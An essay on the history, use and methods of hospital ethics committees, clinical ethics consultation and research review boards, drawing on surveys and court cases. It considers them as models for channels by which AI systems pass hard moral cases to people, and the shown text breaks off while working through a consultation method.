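# Hospital Ethics Committees and Clinical Ethics Consultation as Models for Escalating Hard Moral Cases from AI Systems

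## What ethics committees, consultation services and review boards are, and where they came from

A hospital ethics committee is a standing group, drawn from several professions, that advises on moral questions in patient care and often also writes policy and teaches staff. Clinical ethics consultation is help from a committee, a small team or a single consultant with a moral question about a particular patient. A research review board, called an institutional review board in the United States and a research ethics committee in Britain, must approve a study on people before it starts. All three pass hard moral cases from the people who first meet them to others with more distance or authority. Developers of AI systems now face the question of whether those systems should have a similar way to pass on hard cases.

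A teaching case in the 2016 *AMA Journal of Ethics* issue *Clinical Ethics Consultation* describes the kind of case a hospital refers to its ethics committee. An emergency physician, Dr. Rodriguez, admits an unconscious man whom paramedics have flown in from 200 miles away. His daughter found him next to an empty bottle of barbiturates. The paramedics found in his pocket a do-not-resuscitate form and a letter about his belief in rational suicide. The daughter has told them to disregard any such form because she thinks he was depressed. Rodriguez phones the man's psychiatrist, who saw him four years earlier, when he already had a progressive neurological disease, and judged that he was not depressed and was capable of refusing resuscitation. The man's breathing is failing, and Rodriguez would normally put in a breathing tube at once, but she calls the director of the hospital's ethics committee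 instead.

She knows what will happen with the tube and without it, but her medical training does not settle whether a refusal that the man signed while facing a slow illness still holds after an overdose, or how much his daughter's word should count against his letter. The director listens to her summary and reasons that she may withhold the tube. She thinks for as long as she dares and does not intubate, and the man dies half an hour later. The daughter then arrives with news that neither of them had. Her father's younger brother died two months ago, and her father had been "acting depressed" since. The daughter objects that the consultation was a short talk with someone who knew nothing about him.

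The new fact doesn't prove the advice wrong, since the letter may still have expressed what the man wanted. But the director heard only what Rodriguez could tell him, and nobody could reverse the result. A tube would have allowed time to hear from the daughter, but it would have done to the man what he had refused in writing. Every referral includes a choice about what to do while an answer is pending, the holding action, even if nobody thinks about it. The decision stayed with Rodriguez throughout. The director gave her a reason and a kind of permission, and she could have ignored both.

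### How the three institutions differ

| | Ethics committee | Clinical ethics consultation | Research review board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | Nobody under US federal law; a hospital's own policy may require it for listed cases | The same; usually someone involved in the patient's care asks | Every US institution that does federally funded research on people |
| When it acts | During care, and afterwards on policy and past cases | During care, while the decision is open | Before research starts, with monitoring afterwards |
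| Force of its word | Mostly advisory | Advisory | Binding: without approval the study may not begin |
| Whom it protects | Patients, above all those who cannot speak for themselves; in practice clinicians and the hospital too | The patient, with family and clinicians as parties to the discussion | The people on whom researchers experiment |

A hospital's ethics consultation service is often part of its ethics committee. George Annas and Michael Grodin, who teach health law and ethics at Boston University, write in the AMA Journal of Ethics that hospital committees commonly meet once a month. That is too infrequent to help a patient like the one in Dr. Rodriguez's emergency room, so one or two representatives handle live cases. Annas and Grodin think the full committee would do better to keep to policy and education.

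A committee's advice can also be hard to refuse, although it isn't binding. Annas and Grodin report that some physicians they have worked with find it extremely difficult to go against a committee, because if the patient then does worse, a lawyer would have a strong case against the physician. Once an expert committee has endorsed a plan as good clinical practice, however, they put the chance of a successful lawsuit near zero. They suspect that this effect on legal risk keeps some physicians from consulting a committee at all.

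Annas and Grodin argue that research boards have a veto, while bedside committees have none, because investigators and treating doctors have different loyalties. A treating doctor is supposed to act for the patient, whereas an investigator wants knowledge that will benefit society and may use the patient as a means of getting it. That is a reason to require someone else's approval. Federal regulations also give the board a fairly narrow list of things to check, chiefly whether the expected benefits justify the risks and whether the subjects give informed consent. Bedside cases are hard to reduce to such a list. In the same issue, Karel-Bart Celie and Kenneth Prager point out that correct consent procedure is necessary at the bedside too, but does not by itself show that anyone has respected the patient.

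Some hospitals once gave committees of physicians a veto over treatment by requiring their approval before a colleague could perform an abortion. The US Supreme Court ended that requirement in 1973 in *Doe v. Bolton*, ruling that it interfered with the rights of women and their physicians.

### Seattle: choosing who gets dialysis

The best-known early committee arose from a shortage of dialysis places. Around 1960 Belding Scribner, a physician at Swedish Hospital in Seattle, made long-term dialysis possible. Earlier machines could use each artery and vein only once, so patients ran out of places to connect. Scribner's permanent shunt, which had a shut-off valve, let doctors use the same site repeatedly and keep people with failed kidneys alive indefinitely. He persuaded the hospital's administrators to open 17 outpatient places, but far more patients needed them. A few medical criteria ruled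 out some candidates, but Scribner saw that medicine offered no way to rank the rest.

So he appointed an Admissions and Policy Committee of a surgeon and several lay people he thought represented the community: a minister, a housewife, a lawyer, a banker, a labor leader and a state official. They considered each candidate's age, sex, education, job, income, wealth, marital status, dependents, references, past achievements and potential. After Scribner described this at a media convention in 1962, the *New York Times* put it on the front page, *Life* magazine then covered it, and the group became known as the "God Committee".

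Critics objected more to the committee's criteria than to the fact that it chose among patients. They said it was measuring "social worth" by its members' own standards. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey argued in a 1974 book that the indicators, often unspoken, reflected middle-class American values. *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983), a report by a US presidential commission on medical ethics, later quoted them on this point. A laborer with no savings and a patchy work record would have done badly on several criteria that had no bearing on whether dialysis would work for him. The members eventually dropped the social-worth criteria and relied on professional psychological assessments. Fox and Swazey took the change as evidence of the members' "profound disquiet" at having to play God.

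The Seattle committee decided which patients got treatment, whereas a modern ethics committee usually advises on one patient's care. Mark Aulisio, a bioethicist at Case Western Reserve University who recounts this history in the AMA Journal of Ethics, does not consider the Seattle committee the first ethics committee in today's sense. But he finds in it the conditions that later produced such committees: a technology that created new options, questions that medical science could not answer, people with different values, and little time.

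### Research: from a condition of funding to federal law

Review of research on people has an older, separate history. According to *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany*, a history centered on the commission at Ulm, American institutions set up "radioisotope committees" and "subcommittees on human use" in the late 1940s. Swedish medical faculties followed in the 1960s, British institutions from the second half of that decade, and German ones in the early 1970s.

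In February 1966 the US Public Health Service, a major funder of medical research, made committee review a condition of its grants. Colleagues of the investigator had to examine in advance the rights and welfare of the subjects, the way the investigator would obtain consent, and the balance of risks and benefits. That June the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that exposed a series of abusive studies. In 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed that the Public Health Service itself had for forty years followed untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, whom its researchers had enrolled by deception. The agency had continued the study for six years after issuing its 1966 policy, although no honest review of that kind could have passed it.

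Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutional review boards for federally supported research on people. By the mid-1970s, these researchers needed a board's approval before starting a study, while doctors deciding whether to withdraw life support had no designated person or group to consult.

### Quinlan: a court sends doctors to a committee

In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes. Doctors in New Jersey put her on a respirator. She developed cycles of sleeping and waking but had no awareness, a condition the experts at trial described as a chronic persistent vegetative state. Months later, after talking to their parish priest, her parents asked the doctors to take her off the respirator. The doctors refused because they believed medical standards forbade it, and the trial judge sided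 with them. In March 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously reversed his decision. It held that Quinlan's right of privacy allowed her to refuse such treatment and that her father could exercise that right for her.

The procedure that the court attached to this right mattered most for ethics committees. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the justices took up a proposal by Karen Teel, a pediatrician. She had written that physicians, with little or no dialogue, make ethical judgments they are sometimes ill-equipped to make, and that a committee of physicians, social workers, attorneys and theologians could share the burden. The justices liked the shared responsibility best, and compared it to having several judges hear a difficult appeal. They thought a committee would also screen out cases in which the family or the physician had unworthy motives. They wanted doctors to make these judgments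 without fear of being sued or prosecuted. They wrote that sending every such decision to a court for confirmation would intrude on medicine's field of competence and be "impossibly cumbersome".

The order, reprinted in the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study*, requires the guardian and the family to agree. The attending physicians must conclude that the patient has no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state" and that life support should stop. They then consult the hospital's ethics committee. If the committee agrees about the prognosis, the doctors may withdraw the respirator, and nobody involved faces civil or criminal liability.

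This was a muddle from the start, because the committee was called an ethics committee but had a neurological question to answer. The President's Commission later remarked that there was little, if anything, distinctly ethical about it. New Jersey hospitals ended up with "prognosis committees" of neurologists and neurosurgeons, without the social workers and theologians Teel had included. The justices had also accepted Teel's statement that many hospitals already had ethics committees, which was almost certainly false, as a survey soon suggested.

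Quinlan's doctors were right that she would not regain awareness, which was the point on which the court wanted a second opinion, but they were badly wrong about how long she would survive. No physician in the case would say that she could live more than a year, and the experts expected her to die soon after the respirator was removed. M. Sara Rosenthal writes in The Hastings Center's *50 Years After Quinlan* that she went on breathing by herself for nine years, until June 1985.

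Not every court wanted committees in this role. In the 1977 *Saikewicz* case, the highest court of Massachusetts took a "dim view" of handing life-and-death questions to any committee, however well constituted, and claimed them for judges. The President's Commission weighed the arguments for and against review by judges. Judges work in public, give reasons, try to treat like cases alike and have no stake in the outcome, but they are also slow and expensive. In one New York case, the patient, a member of a religious order known as Brother Fox, died before the litigation ended, and his care during it cost $87,000. A court case also turns families and doctors into formal opponents. Judges who lack medical knowledge may simply accept the treating physician's recommendation, leaving the patient without a real review despite the expense. The Commission concluded that families and practitioners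 make enough mistakes to need a check, but that hospitals should provide it instead of routine review by judges.

### From 1% of hospitals to most of them

In March 1983 the Commission's chairman, Morris Abram, sent its report to the President and Congress with a plea for hospitals to develop internal review. The Commission did not insist on one form of review, which could range from confirming a prognosis to making the decision outright.

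It had also funded a national survey of these committees. For *A National Survey of Hospital Ethics Committees*, Youngner, Jackson, Coulton and colleagues (1983) telephoned 602 hospitals and looked for committees that could take part in a specific case before the final decision. They found 17, all in hospitals with more than 200 beds, and estimated that about 1% of US hospitals had one. Seven of the 17 were in New Jersey, where the Quinlan ruling applied. Physicians made up 57% of the members. The average committee reviewed about one case a year, and most only gave advice. Patients could attend meetings at 19% of the committees and request meetings at 25%. The chairmen rated their committees as effective, but Youngner and colleagues conceded that these ratings might be defensive.

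A dispute over newborns gave hospitals a stronger motive to form ethics committees. In 1982 a baby with Down syndrome and a blocked esophagus died in Bloomington, Indiana, after his parents declined surgery. The Reagan administration responded with the "Baby Doe" rules, which treated such decisions as possible discrimination against disabled people and brought federal investigators to hospitals. Pediatricians and hospital associations proposed ethics committees as an alternative, and the government's 1984 version of the rules encouraged hospitals to set up review committees for infants. Courts later threw out the administration's rules, but Congress had meanwhile added a standard to child-abuse law that required treatment except in listed circumstances, such as when it would merely prolong dying. The committees remained, and by the late 1980s more than 60% of US hospitals had one, according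 to Aulisio.

The last push came from accreditation, the private inspection system on which most hospitals depend. The Joint Commission, which runs it, had recommended that hospitals have a "mechanism" for ethical issues. In 1992 it made this a requirement, but did not specify what the mechanism should be. The wording has since changed, and *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of clinical ethicists' jobs and pay, quotes the 2023 version, which asks for a process that lets staff, patients and families address ethical issues. A committee would satisfy this, but a much simpler process might too.

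A survey of a random sample of 600 general hospitals in 1999 and 2000 found ethics consultation services in 81% of them, and in all of those with more than 400 beds. This is a real rise from the earlier 1%, although that figure counted committees able to intervene in a case, while the later one counted any service that offered consultation. Neither figure measures how often hospitals used these services, and the median service in the later survey handled three consultations a year.

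### What an AI escalation channel is

An AI escalation channel is a route by which an AI system passes a case it should not settle alone to people who can advise or decide. Suppose an AI agent is handling insurance appeals, and its operator's rule would end home nursing for a patient whose situation the rule's drafters clearly never imagined. The agent could apply the rule or depart from it on its own judgment. With a channel, it could also send the case to a person, with the facts and the question, and leave the nursing in place until an answer came back. Dr. Rodriguez likewise described her case and asked for advice by telephone, but while she waited she left the man without a breathing tube, and his breathing kept failing.

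The comparison with hospitals arises because some developers want their systems to behave more like professionals than like rule-followers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, favors good judgment over strict rules in most cases, much as people trust experienced senior professionals to use their judgment. It also asks the model not to undermine human oversight, even when the model is confident in its own reasoning. A senior professional in a hospital can call someone for advice, but Claude, as the constitution acknowledges, often cannot take time to reflect or consult trusted colleagues before acting.

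It is less clear which hospital institution such a channel should resemble. A consultation service leaves the decision with the person who asked, which makes sense for a physician who has a license, a patient and legal responsibility for the result. An AI system has none of these, which is a reason to make the channel's decisions closer to binding, like a review board's. But a review board judges written proposals before work begins, when no patient urgently needs a decision.

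## Which cases are referred, and which never arrive

Ethics consultants mostly wait for someone to call them. Before calling, a nurse, doctor or relative has to notice that a question about a patient's care is partly a moral one. They also have to want help with it, know that the hospital has an ethics service and how to reach it, believe that someone in their position may call, and expect the call to do more good than harm. A case can drop out at any of these points. Hospitals have no way to count the cases that do, so their records cover only the consultations they held.

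### How many cases arrive

Ellen Fox, a bioethics consultant, led the two surveys that give the best national figures for the United States. The first, by Fox, Myers and Pearlman, was conducted in 1999 and 2000 and found consultation services in 81% of general hospitals. Fox, Danis and colleagues conducted the follow-up between March 2017 and September 2018 and reported it in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2021). Both surveys used random samples of 600 hospitals and oversampled large ones, because they hold most of the consultations. Each size group's share of the sample matched its share of the country's hospital beds. Hospitals with 500 or more beds are 6% of American general hospitals but made up 27% of the follow-up sample. The researchers then weighted the answers to represent the country as a whole.

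One person answered for each hospital. In the follow-up, a research assistant phoned the switchboard and asked for the ethics consultant or the ethics committee. If that failed, the assistant tried the chief executive's office, the chaplain and the patient representative, until someone confirmed that they were the "best informant", the person most actively involved in ethics consultation there. Informants at 77.1% of the hospitals took part, compared with 87.4% in the earlier survey. This is a sensible way to estimate how many consultations a service holds, although Fox and colleagues presume that most informants answered from memory. But the person who does the consultations is unlikely to know how many nurses considered calling but decided against it.

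The median service in the follow-up had handled three case consultations in the previous year, no more than in the earlier survey. The mean was 17.1, and the range was 0 to 750. About 14% of services had handled none, and 7% had handled more than 60. The estimated national total still rose by 94%, from 35,000 a year to 68,000, and nearly all of the growth came from hospitals with at least 400 beds. The table shows Fox and colleagues' medians for hospitals with an ethics service.

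| Hospital beds | Share of US general hospitals | Median consultations a year, 1999–2000 | Median consultations a year, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 50.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 100–199 | 21.2% | 3 | 4 |
| 200–299 | 11.8% | 6 | 6 |
| 300–399 | 6.9% | 10 | 14 |
| 400–499 | 3.8% | 12 | 26.5 |
| 500 or more | 6.2% | 15 | 32 |

Among the smallest hospitals, which make up half of the total, 24% had no ethics consultation service, and 27% of those with one had not used it in the past year, so only about 55% of the smallest hospitals had held a consultation in that time.

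Requests for consultation are rare in Italy as well as in the United States. *Clinical ethics consultation among Italian ethics committee* (De Panfilis, Merlo and colleagues, 2019) found 48 committees that offered consultation on cases. In 2016, 25 of them received no requests, and another 14 received one or two.

Bigger American hospitals have more patients, and probably sicker ones, which may explain part of why they do more ethics consultations. But the number of beds can't explain all of the difference, because consultations per 100 beds also rise steeply with size. Fox and Duke (2021), in a companion paper, ran a regression on the follow-up data and found that size, teaching status and urban location affected the caseload mainly through staffing. The number of full-time ethics staff mattered most. They call ethics consultation "supply-sensitive care", meaning that the amount depends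 on the hospital's capacity to provide it as well as on patients' needs. Causation probably runs both ways, since a service with many calls has a good argument for hiring, and a survey taken at a single point in time can't separate the two effects.

Studies of other institutions fit this reading. *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, a German survey, found that 41% of hospices with a trained ethics consultant on the team had six or more consultations a year, compared with 23% of those without one. *Demand and Supply* (2023), a study of 104 American children's hospitals, found no significant association between a hospital's size and its number of ethics consultations.

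Most American hospitals provide no funded staff time for their ethics program. The share was 76.3% in another analysis of the follow-up's 600 hospitals, led by Marion Danis, a physician at the US National Institutes of Health, and described in the trade-press report *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* (2021). Large hospitals tended to name a shortage of time, money or staff as their main difficulty, while the smallest more often named underuse by staff who did not know about the service, did not understand it or saw no need for it. At the smallest hospitals, 71% of informants called their funding sufficient, against 32% at the largest, presumably because a service that gets one call a year needs little money.

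### Who asks, and what prompts them

In every hospital with an active service in the follow-up survey, the informant said that anyone involved in a case could request a consultation. The share of services that needed permission from the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, was 2.4%, down from 9% in the earlier survey. But 55% required someone to notify the attending first, and 25% required notice to the patient or surrogate. So a nurse who disagrees with the attending can usually call the ethics service without the attending's agreement, but at more than half of these hospitals the attending will find out.

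Physicians request most ethics consultations, at least where researchers have counted. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* covers 243 consultations at a German university hospital between 2008 and 2019. Physicians requested 81% of them, relatives 9.5% and nurses 4.9%. Only one request came from a patient. *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* describes a similar imbalance and suggests it may arise because the consultations dealt more with decisions about medical treatment than with the moral problems that arise in nursing.

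American patients seldom request consultations either. Relias Media's *Patients Can Request Ethics Consults, But Almost None Do* reports that some who do ask want a treatment the staff have refused, and others want help with a complaint against the hospital. One ethicist it interviewed says the outcome is "almost never what the patient or family wants". A family that hears this from others on the ward has little reason to request a consultation.

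Doctors who request an ethics consultation more often want help with a conflict or a distressing situation than with a moral question. *What triggers requests for ethics consultations?* (DuVal, Sartorius and colleagues, 2001) reports telephone interviews with 344 American internists, most of them specialists in cancer or critical care. About nine in ten could recall a recent ethical dilemma, but only 190 (55%) had ever requested an ethics consultation. About a third of these 190 had made their latest request because they wanted help with a conflict, and one recalled that the two sides "couldn't agree, it came to a standoff". Another 10% wanted help with a patient or relative they found difficult, and almost 9% described fear, frustration or other distress. Around 13% needed help with a clinical decision or a plan of care, and 8% had a legal or regulatory question. Only 4% wanted help thinking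 through the ethical issues.

DuVal and colleagues had expected something like this. They explained the low use of consultation by saying that busy doctors request one when they face a concrete difficulty, but not for a moral quandary alone. The evidence is limited because the doctors reported on their own behavior and nobody interviewed nurses or families. The interviews also date from 1999 and 2000. The better-known paper from the same project, *A National Survey of U.S. Internists' Experiences with Ethical Dilemmas* (2004), uses the same 344 doctors, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

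If the finding holds, most cases are referred because of conflict, which biases the selection. When a patient's children and her doctors agree on a plan that she would have rejected, for example, there is no dispute to prompt a referral. Moral problems that cause no visible conflict at the bedside are also easy to miss. The internists seldom mentioned consultations about fairness, mainly access to care, though nearly all of them worked in a country where many patients lacked insurance.

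Some cases without open conflict are still referred. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues, 2021) surveyed hospital staff in San Diego and found that 45% of the physicians who had used the ethics service said they had wanted help with an unrepresented patient, one who cannot make decisions and has no surrogate. Such a patient has no relative to dispute the doctor's decisions, but the doctor still has the practical problem of a consent form that no one can sign.

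### Why people hold back

The San Diego survey comes closest to showing where cases drop out. The University of California's ethics service there has five consultants who take turns on call day and night. It handles about 115 consultations a year across three hospitals and a cardiovascular center with 808 beds in total, which is busy by national standards. In 2019 Cederquist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to about 3,800 physicians, nurses and advance practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. At least 85% of each profession had faced an ethical dilemma at work, but only 51% of the physicians and 35% of the nurses had ever requested a consultation. More than half of those who never had chose "other" as a reason, though they could choose more than one.

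| Reason for never asking | Physicians (73) | Advance practice providers (18) | Nurses (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never felt the need | 41% | 22% | 26% |
| Did not know the service existed | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| Did not know how to contact it | 16% | 28% | 31% |
| Thought the attending would not agree | 3% | 17% | 17% |
| Thought it would slow or complicate the decision | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Did not believe consultations help | 0% | 0% | 6% |

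Only about one physician in ten and one nurse in eighteen replied, so the percentages are rough, and people with a grievance or a special interest may have been more likely to answer. The lack of awareness is still striking, because most of those who replied had worked there for more than five years, and the consultants had believed that everyone knew about them. The hospital lets anyone involved in a patient's care page the consultant, but this does little for staff who don't know they can, such as the nurse who wrote that she or he "did not know nursing could call Ethics".

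The other large difference between the professions is the effect of hierarchy. Nurses were about six times as likely as physicians to say that they had held back from calling ethics because the attending would not agree. Some added that they had followed the chain of command, or that ethics was "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons". These nurses expect the call to fail or to have repercussions for them, though no formal rule stops them from making it.

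It is less clear whether fear of punishment reduces the number of calls. *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* reports on a survey of American nurses and social workers, about half of whom did not see retaliation as a problem. Many of the others had never experienced it but thought the fear realistic. The odds of having requested a consultation were about a third lower among those who feared retaliation, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.89). The study concludes that fear is not associated with fewer requests, but the interval is consistent with a large deterrent effect as well as with none.

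"Never felt the need" is the hardest answer to interpret. Some of the physicians who gave it will have handled the problem well. Cederquist and colleagues point out that others may not have recognized that they needed help, and physicians' own accounts are not enough to separate the two groups. *How physicians face ethical difficulties*, by Hurst, Hull and colleagues, analyzed 310 difficult situations that doctors described. The doctors wanted help, but they also wanted to avoid conflict and to protect their conscience and reputation. Hurst and colleagues warn that such aims can interfere with each other and with doing the right thing. Together with the findings on triggers, this suggests that many doctors request a consultation only after their own efforts to avoid conflict have failed.

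Some people also request an ethics consultation once and never again. In San Diego, they complained that recommendations were vague, that consultants varied in quality, and that some advice was plainly wrong. One respondent wrote, "We will exhaust all other options before going to Ethics."

### Cases that go to other forums

A case that never reaches the consultation service may still be discussed elsewhere in the hospital. Carter, Brockman and colleagues (2018) note in *Why Are There So Few Ethics Consults in Children's Hospitals?* that most children's hospitals hold very few consultations although they treat many ethically complex patients. They hypothesize that staff discuss ethical issues in other forums instead. They list nine at their own hospital, including ethics committee meetings, a nursing ethics forum, lunchtime workshops, ethics rounds in the intensive care unit, palliative care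 team conferences and joint consultations in the fetal health center. Formal consultations account for a tiny percentage of the hospital's ethics discussions. The researchers think this mix of forums is closer to what the first philosophers in hospitals had in mind, and that ethicists should focus on creating regular occasions for staff to talk about values.

This is a plausible account of one hospital with an active ethics culture. Carter and colleagues describe the forums but do not trace cases through them, so they cannot show that hard cases that miss a consultation are discussed elsewhere. They suspect that most hospitals have a similar variety of venues, but leave that question to later research. A small hospital with one consultation a year and no paid ethics staff may well have no such rounds.

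Weekly rounds can catch a problem before it becomes a dispute, which a service that waits for calls rarely does. Lunchtime workshops and lectures are mainly for staff and are usually separate from decisions about a patient's care. A mother who disagrees with her child's doctors needs someone to hear her before they act, which a workshop next month can't provide.

### Mandatory consultation

Hospitals can try to remove the caller's discretion through mandatory consultation, a policy that requires a consultation whenever a listed type of case arises, whether or not anyone wants one. In a study published in 2020, Neal, Pearlman and colleagues looked for such policies at 36 leading American academic hospitals. Only 18 had one, and only about two-thirds of those had put it in writing. The most common triggers were a family's request for treatment that clinicians thought possibly inappropriate,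 and a decision about a patient who could not decide and had no representative. Other triggers varied widely and included sperm retrieval after death, organ donation after the heart has stopped, and starting a patient on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. The study did not measure how often staff complied with the policies.

David Hwang, a Yale neurologist and one of the study's investigators, defends mandates on grounds of fairness, because without a rule, what happens to a patient depends on which doctor is on duty. He imagines a patient with a devastating brain injury whose family wants aggressive treatment that the clinicians oppose. One doctor might call the ethics service, while another might rule out the treatment and leave the family to decide whether to go to court.

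James Kirkpatrick, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Washington, counters that hospitals let doctors decide when to consult a heart specialist, and he sees little sense in standardizing ethics consultations more than cardiology consultations. He would rather teach clinicians when ethics can help. Tim Lahey, who directs clinical ethics at the University of Vermont Medical Center, worries that clinicians will come to see ethicists as outsiders who police them. But his own hospital requires an ethics consultation before an abortion at 22 weeks of pregnancy or later, a rule the ethicists drafted with the clinicians' input.

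One weakness in Kirkpatrick's comparison with cardiology is that doctors usually have no stake in avoiding a cardiologist, whereas the person deciding whether to request an ethics consultation is often a party to the disagreement. The San Diego nurses show how this affects people lower in the hierarchy. The stronger argument against mandates is that they only help when people can check whether the trigger has been met. The record shows whether a patient has a surrogate, but a rule triggered by "possibly inappropriate treatment" applies only after the clinician whose judgment is in question decides that the treatment may be inappropriate.

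Since 2013, Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has required an ethics consultation whenever a patient, relative or clinician asks to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. A surgeon with a graduate degree in bioethics leads a team that includes a nurse practitioner, a social worker and a psychologist. They visit the patient, talk to the staff and hold a structured meeting with the family. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,150 adults in intensive care who went through this process between 2013 and 2020, of whom 437 had neurological conditions.

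Between 2013–2014 and 2018–2020, the share of cases with a conflict between family and clinicians fell from 59.3% to 40.1% among neurological patients and from 44.6% to 30.6% among other patients. Conflicts within the clinical team fell by almost half or more in both groups. Neurological patients also reached a consultation sooner, after an average of 12 days in intensive care instead of 17, and their average hospital stay fell from 30 days to 23. Relatives interviewed afterwards were very satisfied.

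Lin and colleagues credit the mandate with these improvements, but their design can't support that. Every patient in the study was under the mandate, so comparing neurological patients with others shows whose cases were harder, not what would have happened without the rule. Lin and colleagues have no figures from before 2013 or from a hospital without such a policy, and they concede that establishing a cause would take a separate control group. Taiwan also revised its law on end-of-life care in 2013, so doctors and families were adjusting to new legal procedures during the same years. The consultants decided which cases counted as conflicts. Because the number of consultations rose every year, the later patients may also have included more cases that were easy to agree on.

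The study is better evidence about which cases a mandate brings in. In 2018–2020, the team recorded no conflict between family and clinicians for about 60% of the neurological patients and 70% of the others. If doctors in Kaohsiung had requested consultations only for the reasons that the American internists gave, many of these patients would probably never have had one. Lin and colleagues did not test whether consultations helped in these cases. A consultation might reveal that a family has misunderstood the patient's wishes even though everyone agrees, or it might just be one more meeting for a grieving family. The mandate also applies only after someone asks to stop treatment, so it misses patients whose treatment continues for weeks because nobody brings up stopping.

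### What a low count can show

A caseload figure gives the number of cases that reached a consultant, but nobody knows how many should have. The same count of three consultations a year could come from a small hospital that treats few desperately ill patients, one where staff discuss ethical problems well in other settings, or one where nurses are afraid to call.

Comparison between similar hospitals helps a little. Fox says in *Survey: Ethics Consultations Gap Widening Between Small and Large Hospitals* that a major teaching hospital with only ten consultations a year is out of step with its peers, and its managers would do well to ask why. The median for such hospitals in her follow-up was 41. But the peers may themselves hold too few consultations or too many. The comparison is also unreliable because services do not record their cases in a uniform way. That problem led several hospitals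 and health systems to form the group behind Health Care Ethics USA's *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (2024).

Rising numbers are also hard to interpret. Gorka, Craig and Spielman (2017), in *Growing an ethics consultation service*, followed one service for two decades as its requests increased, came from more parts of the hospital and covered more kinds of problem. They argue that the growth was appropriate because the newer cases also needed more interventions and a good deal of time. The work these cases needed is some evidence that staff were not calling about trivial problems, but it is not evidence about the cases that still went unreported. Requests would also grow in this way if ethics consultation were supply-sensitive and the service had more staff to offer.

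The surveys of staff show that some cases are never referred, but not how many. A quarter of the San Diego nurses who had never called the service didn't know there was anyone to call. Unless those nurses never met a problem worth raising, the service missed cases for a reason unrelated to the patients. It is uncertain whether the service also misses cases that patients and families would raise. Danis says in Relias Media's *Survey: Patient and Family Ethical Worries May Go Undetected* that there is little information about their ethical concerns, and she and her colleagues questioned 485 patients and 182 relatives at five hospitals to start filling the gap.

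A hospital could directly estimate how many cases were never referred but should have been. Reviewers would read a random sample of records from patients who had no consultation, talk to the staff and families where possible, and judge how many of the cases deserved one. None of the surveys above used this method. The review would be slow, and records often omit the doubts and arguments that matter. The estimate would also be unreliable if reviewers disagreed about which cases were worth referring.

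## How a consultation is carried out, and what the trials found

When an ethics service receives a request, someone has to decide who will take the case, whom to talk to, and whether to give an answer or help the family and doctors find one. Hospitals make these decisions differently, which makes the trials hard to interpret, because "ethics consultation" may mean quite different things at two hospitals.

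### Committee, team or single consultant

The full committee has the widest range of views. When it includes a nurse, a chaplain, a lawyer and a social worker, someone is more likely to object to a weak argument from a senior physician. But committees are slow to assemble, and the members mostly hear about the patient from whoever presents the case. If they invite the patient's wife, she may have to explain her marriage to a dozen strangers.

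A single consultant can go to the bedside, read the chart, talk to each person alone and come back the next day. But nobody checks her judgment, so if she misreads the family, or has a fixed view about when people should stop treatment, the mistake ends up in her advice.

A small team is the usual compromise, and it was the most common form in the 1999–2000 survey by Fox, Myers and Pearlman. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* describes such a team at the University of California, Irvine. Its members are several physicians, including a medical director with extra ethics training, and people from nursing, spiritual care, and legal and risk management. The treating team starts the consultation, and in most cases the two teams meet to discuss recommendations. The ethics team sees the patient only as needed. This saves time, but the advice must sometimes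 rest on the clinicians' account of the patient, as it did when Dr. Rodriguez phoned her ethics director.

Many ethics consultants have little training for the work. In the 1999–2000 survey, about a third were physicians, nearly a third were nurses, and smaller shares were social workers and chaplains. Only 41% had learned ethics consultation under formal supervision. Fox (2016) reports in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* that only 5% had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. The follow-up survey of 2017–2018 found no change in consultants' level of education.

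Fox doesn't conclude that every hospital needs a professional bioethicist. The smallest hospitals may rarely see a case that calls for advanced skills. If so, a national effort to certify advanced consultants would not help the hospitals with the weakest services.

### One method, step by step

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system for military veterans, teaches its ethics consultants a method called CASES. The letters stand for clarify, assemble, synthesize, explain and support. An invented case shows what each step involves.

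A 74-year-old retired bus driver has spent 19 days in intensive care after pneumonia and a cardiac arrest. He is on a ventilator and dialysis, and he opens his eyes but does not respond to anyone. The attending physician believes the patient will never leave the hospital and wants to withdraw the ventilator. His wife wants treatment to continue. A nurse pages the ethics consultant and says the wife is in denial and the team needs help getting her to agree.

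The consultant starts by clarifying the request. She checks that it is a moral question about a patient's care, since she would send a purely legal question to the hospital's lawyers and a complaint about rudeness to the patient advocate. The nurse's request is a moral question, but its wording assumes an answer. The VA teaches consultants to restate a request as a conflict or uncertainty about values, followed by a question about what would be ethically justifiable. In this case, the attending believes that more treatment only prolongs the man's dying, and his wife believes that he would want to live as long as there is any chance. The question is which decisions are ethically justifiable given that conflict. The consultant also tells the nurse that she will talk to everyone and won't be working to change the wife's mind.

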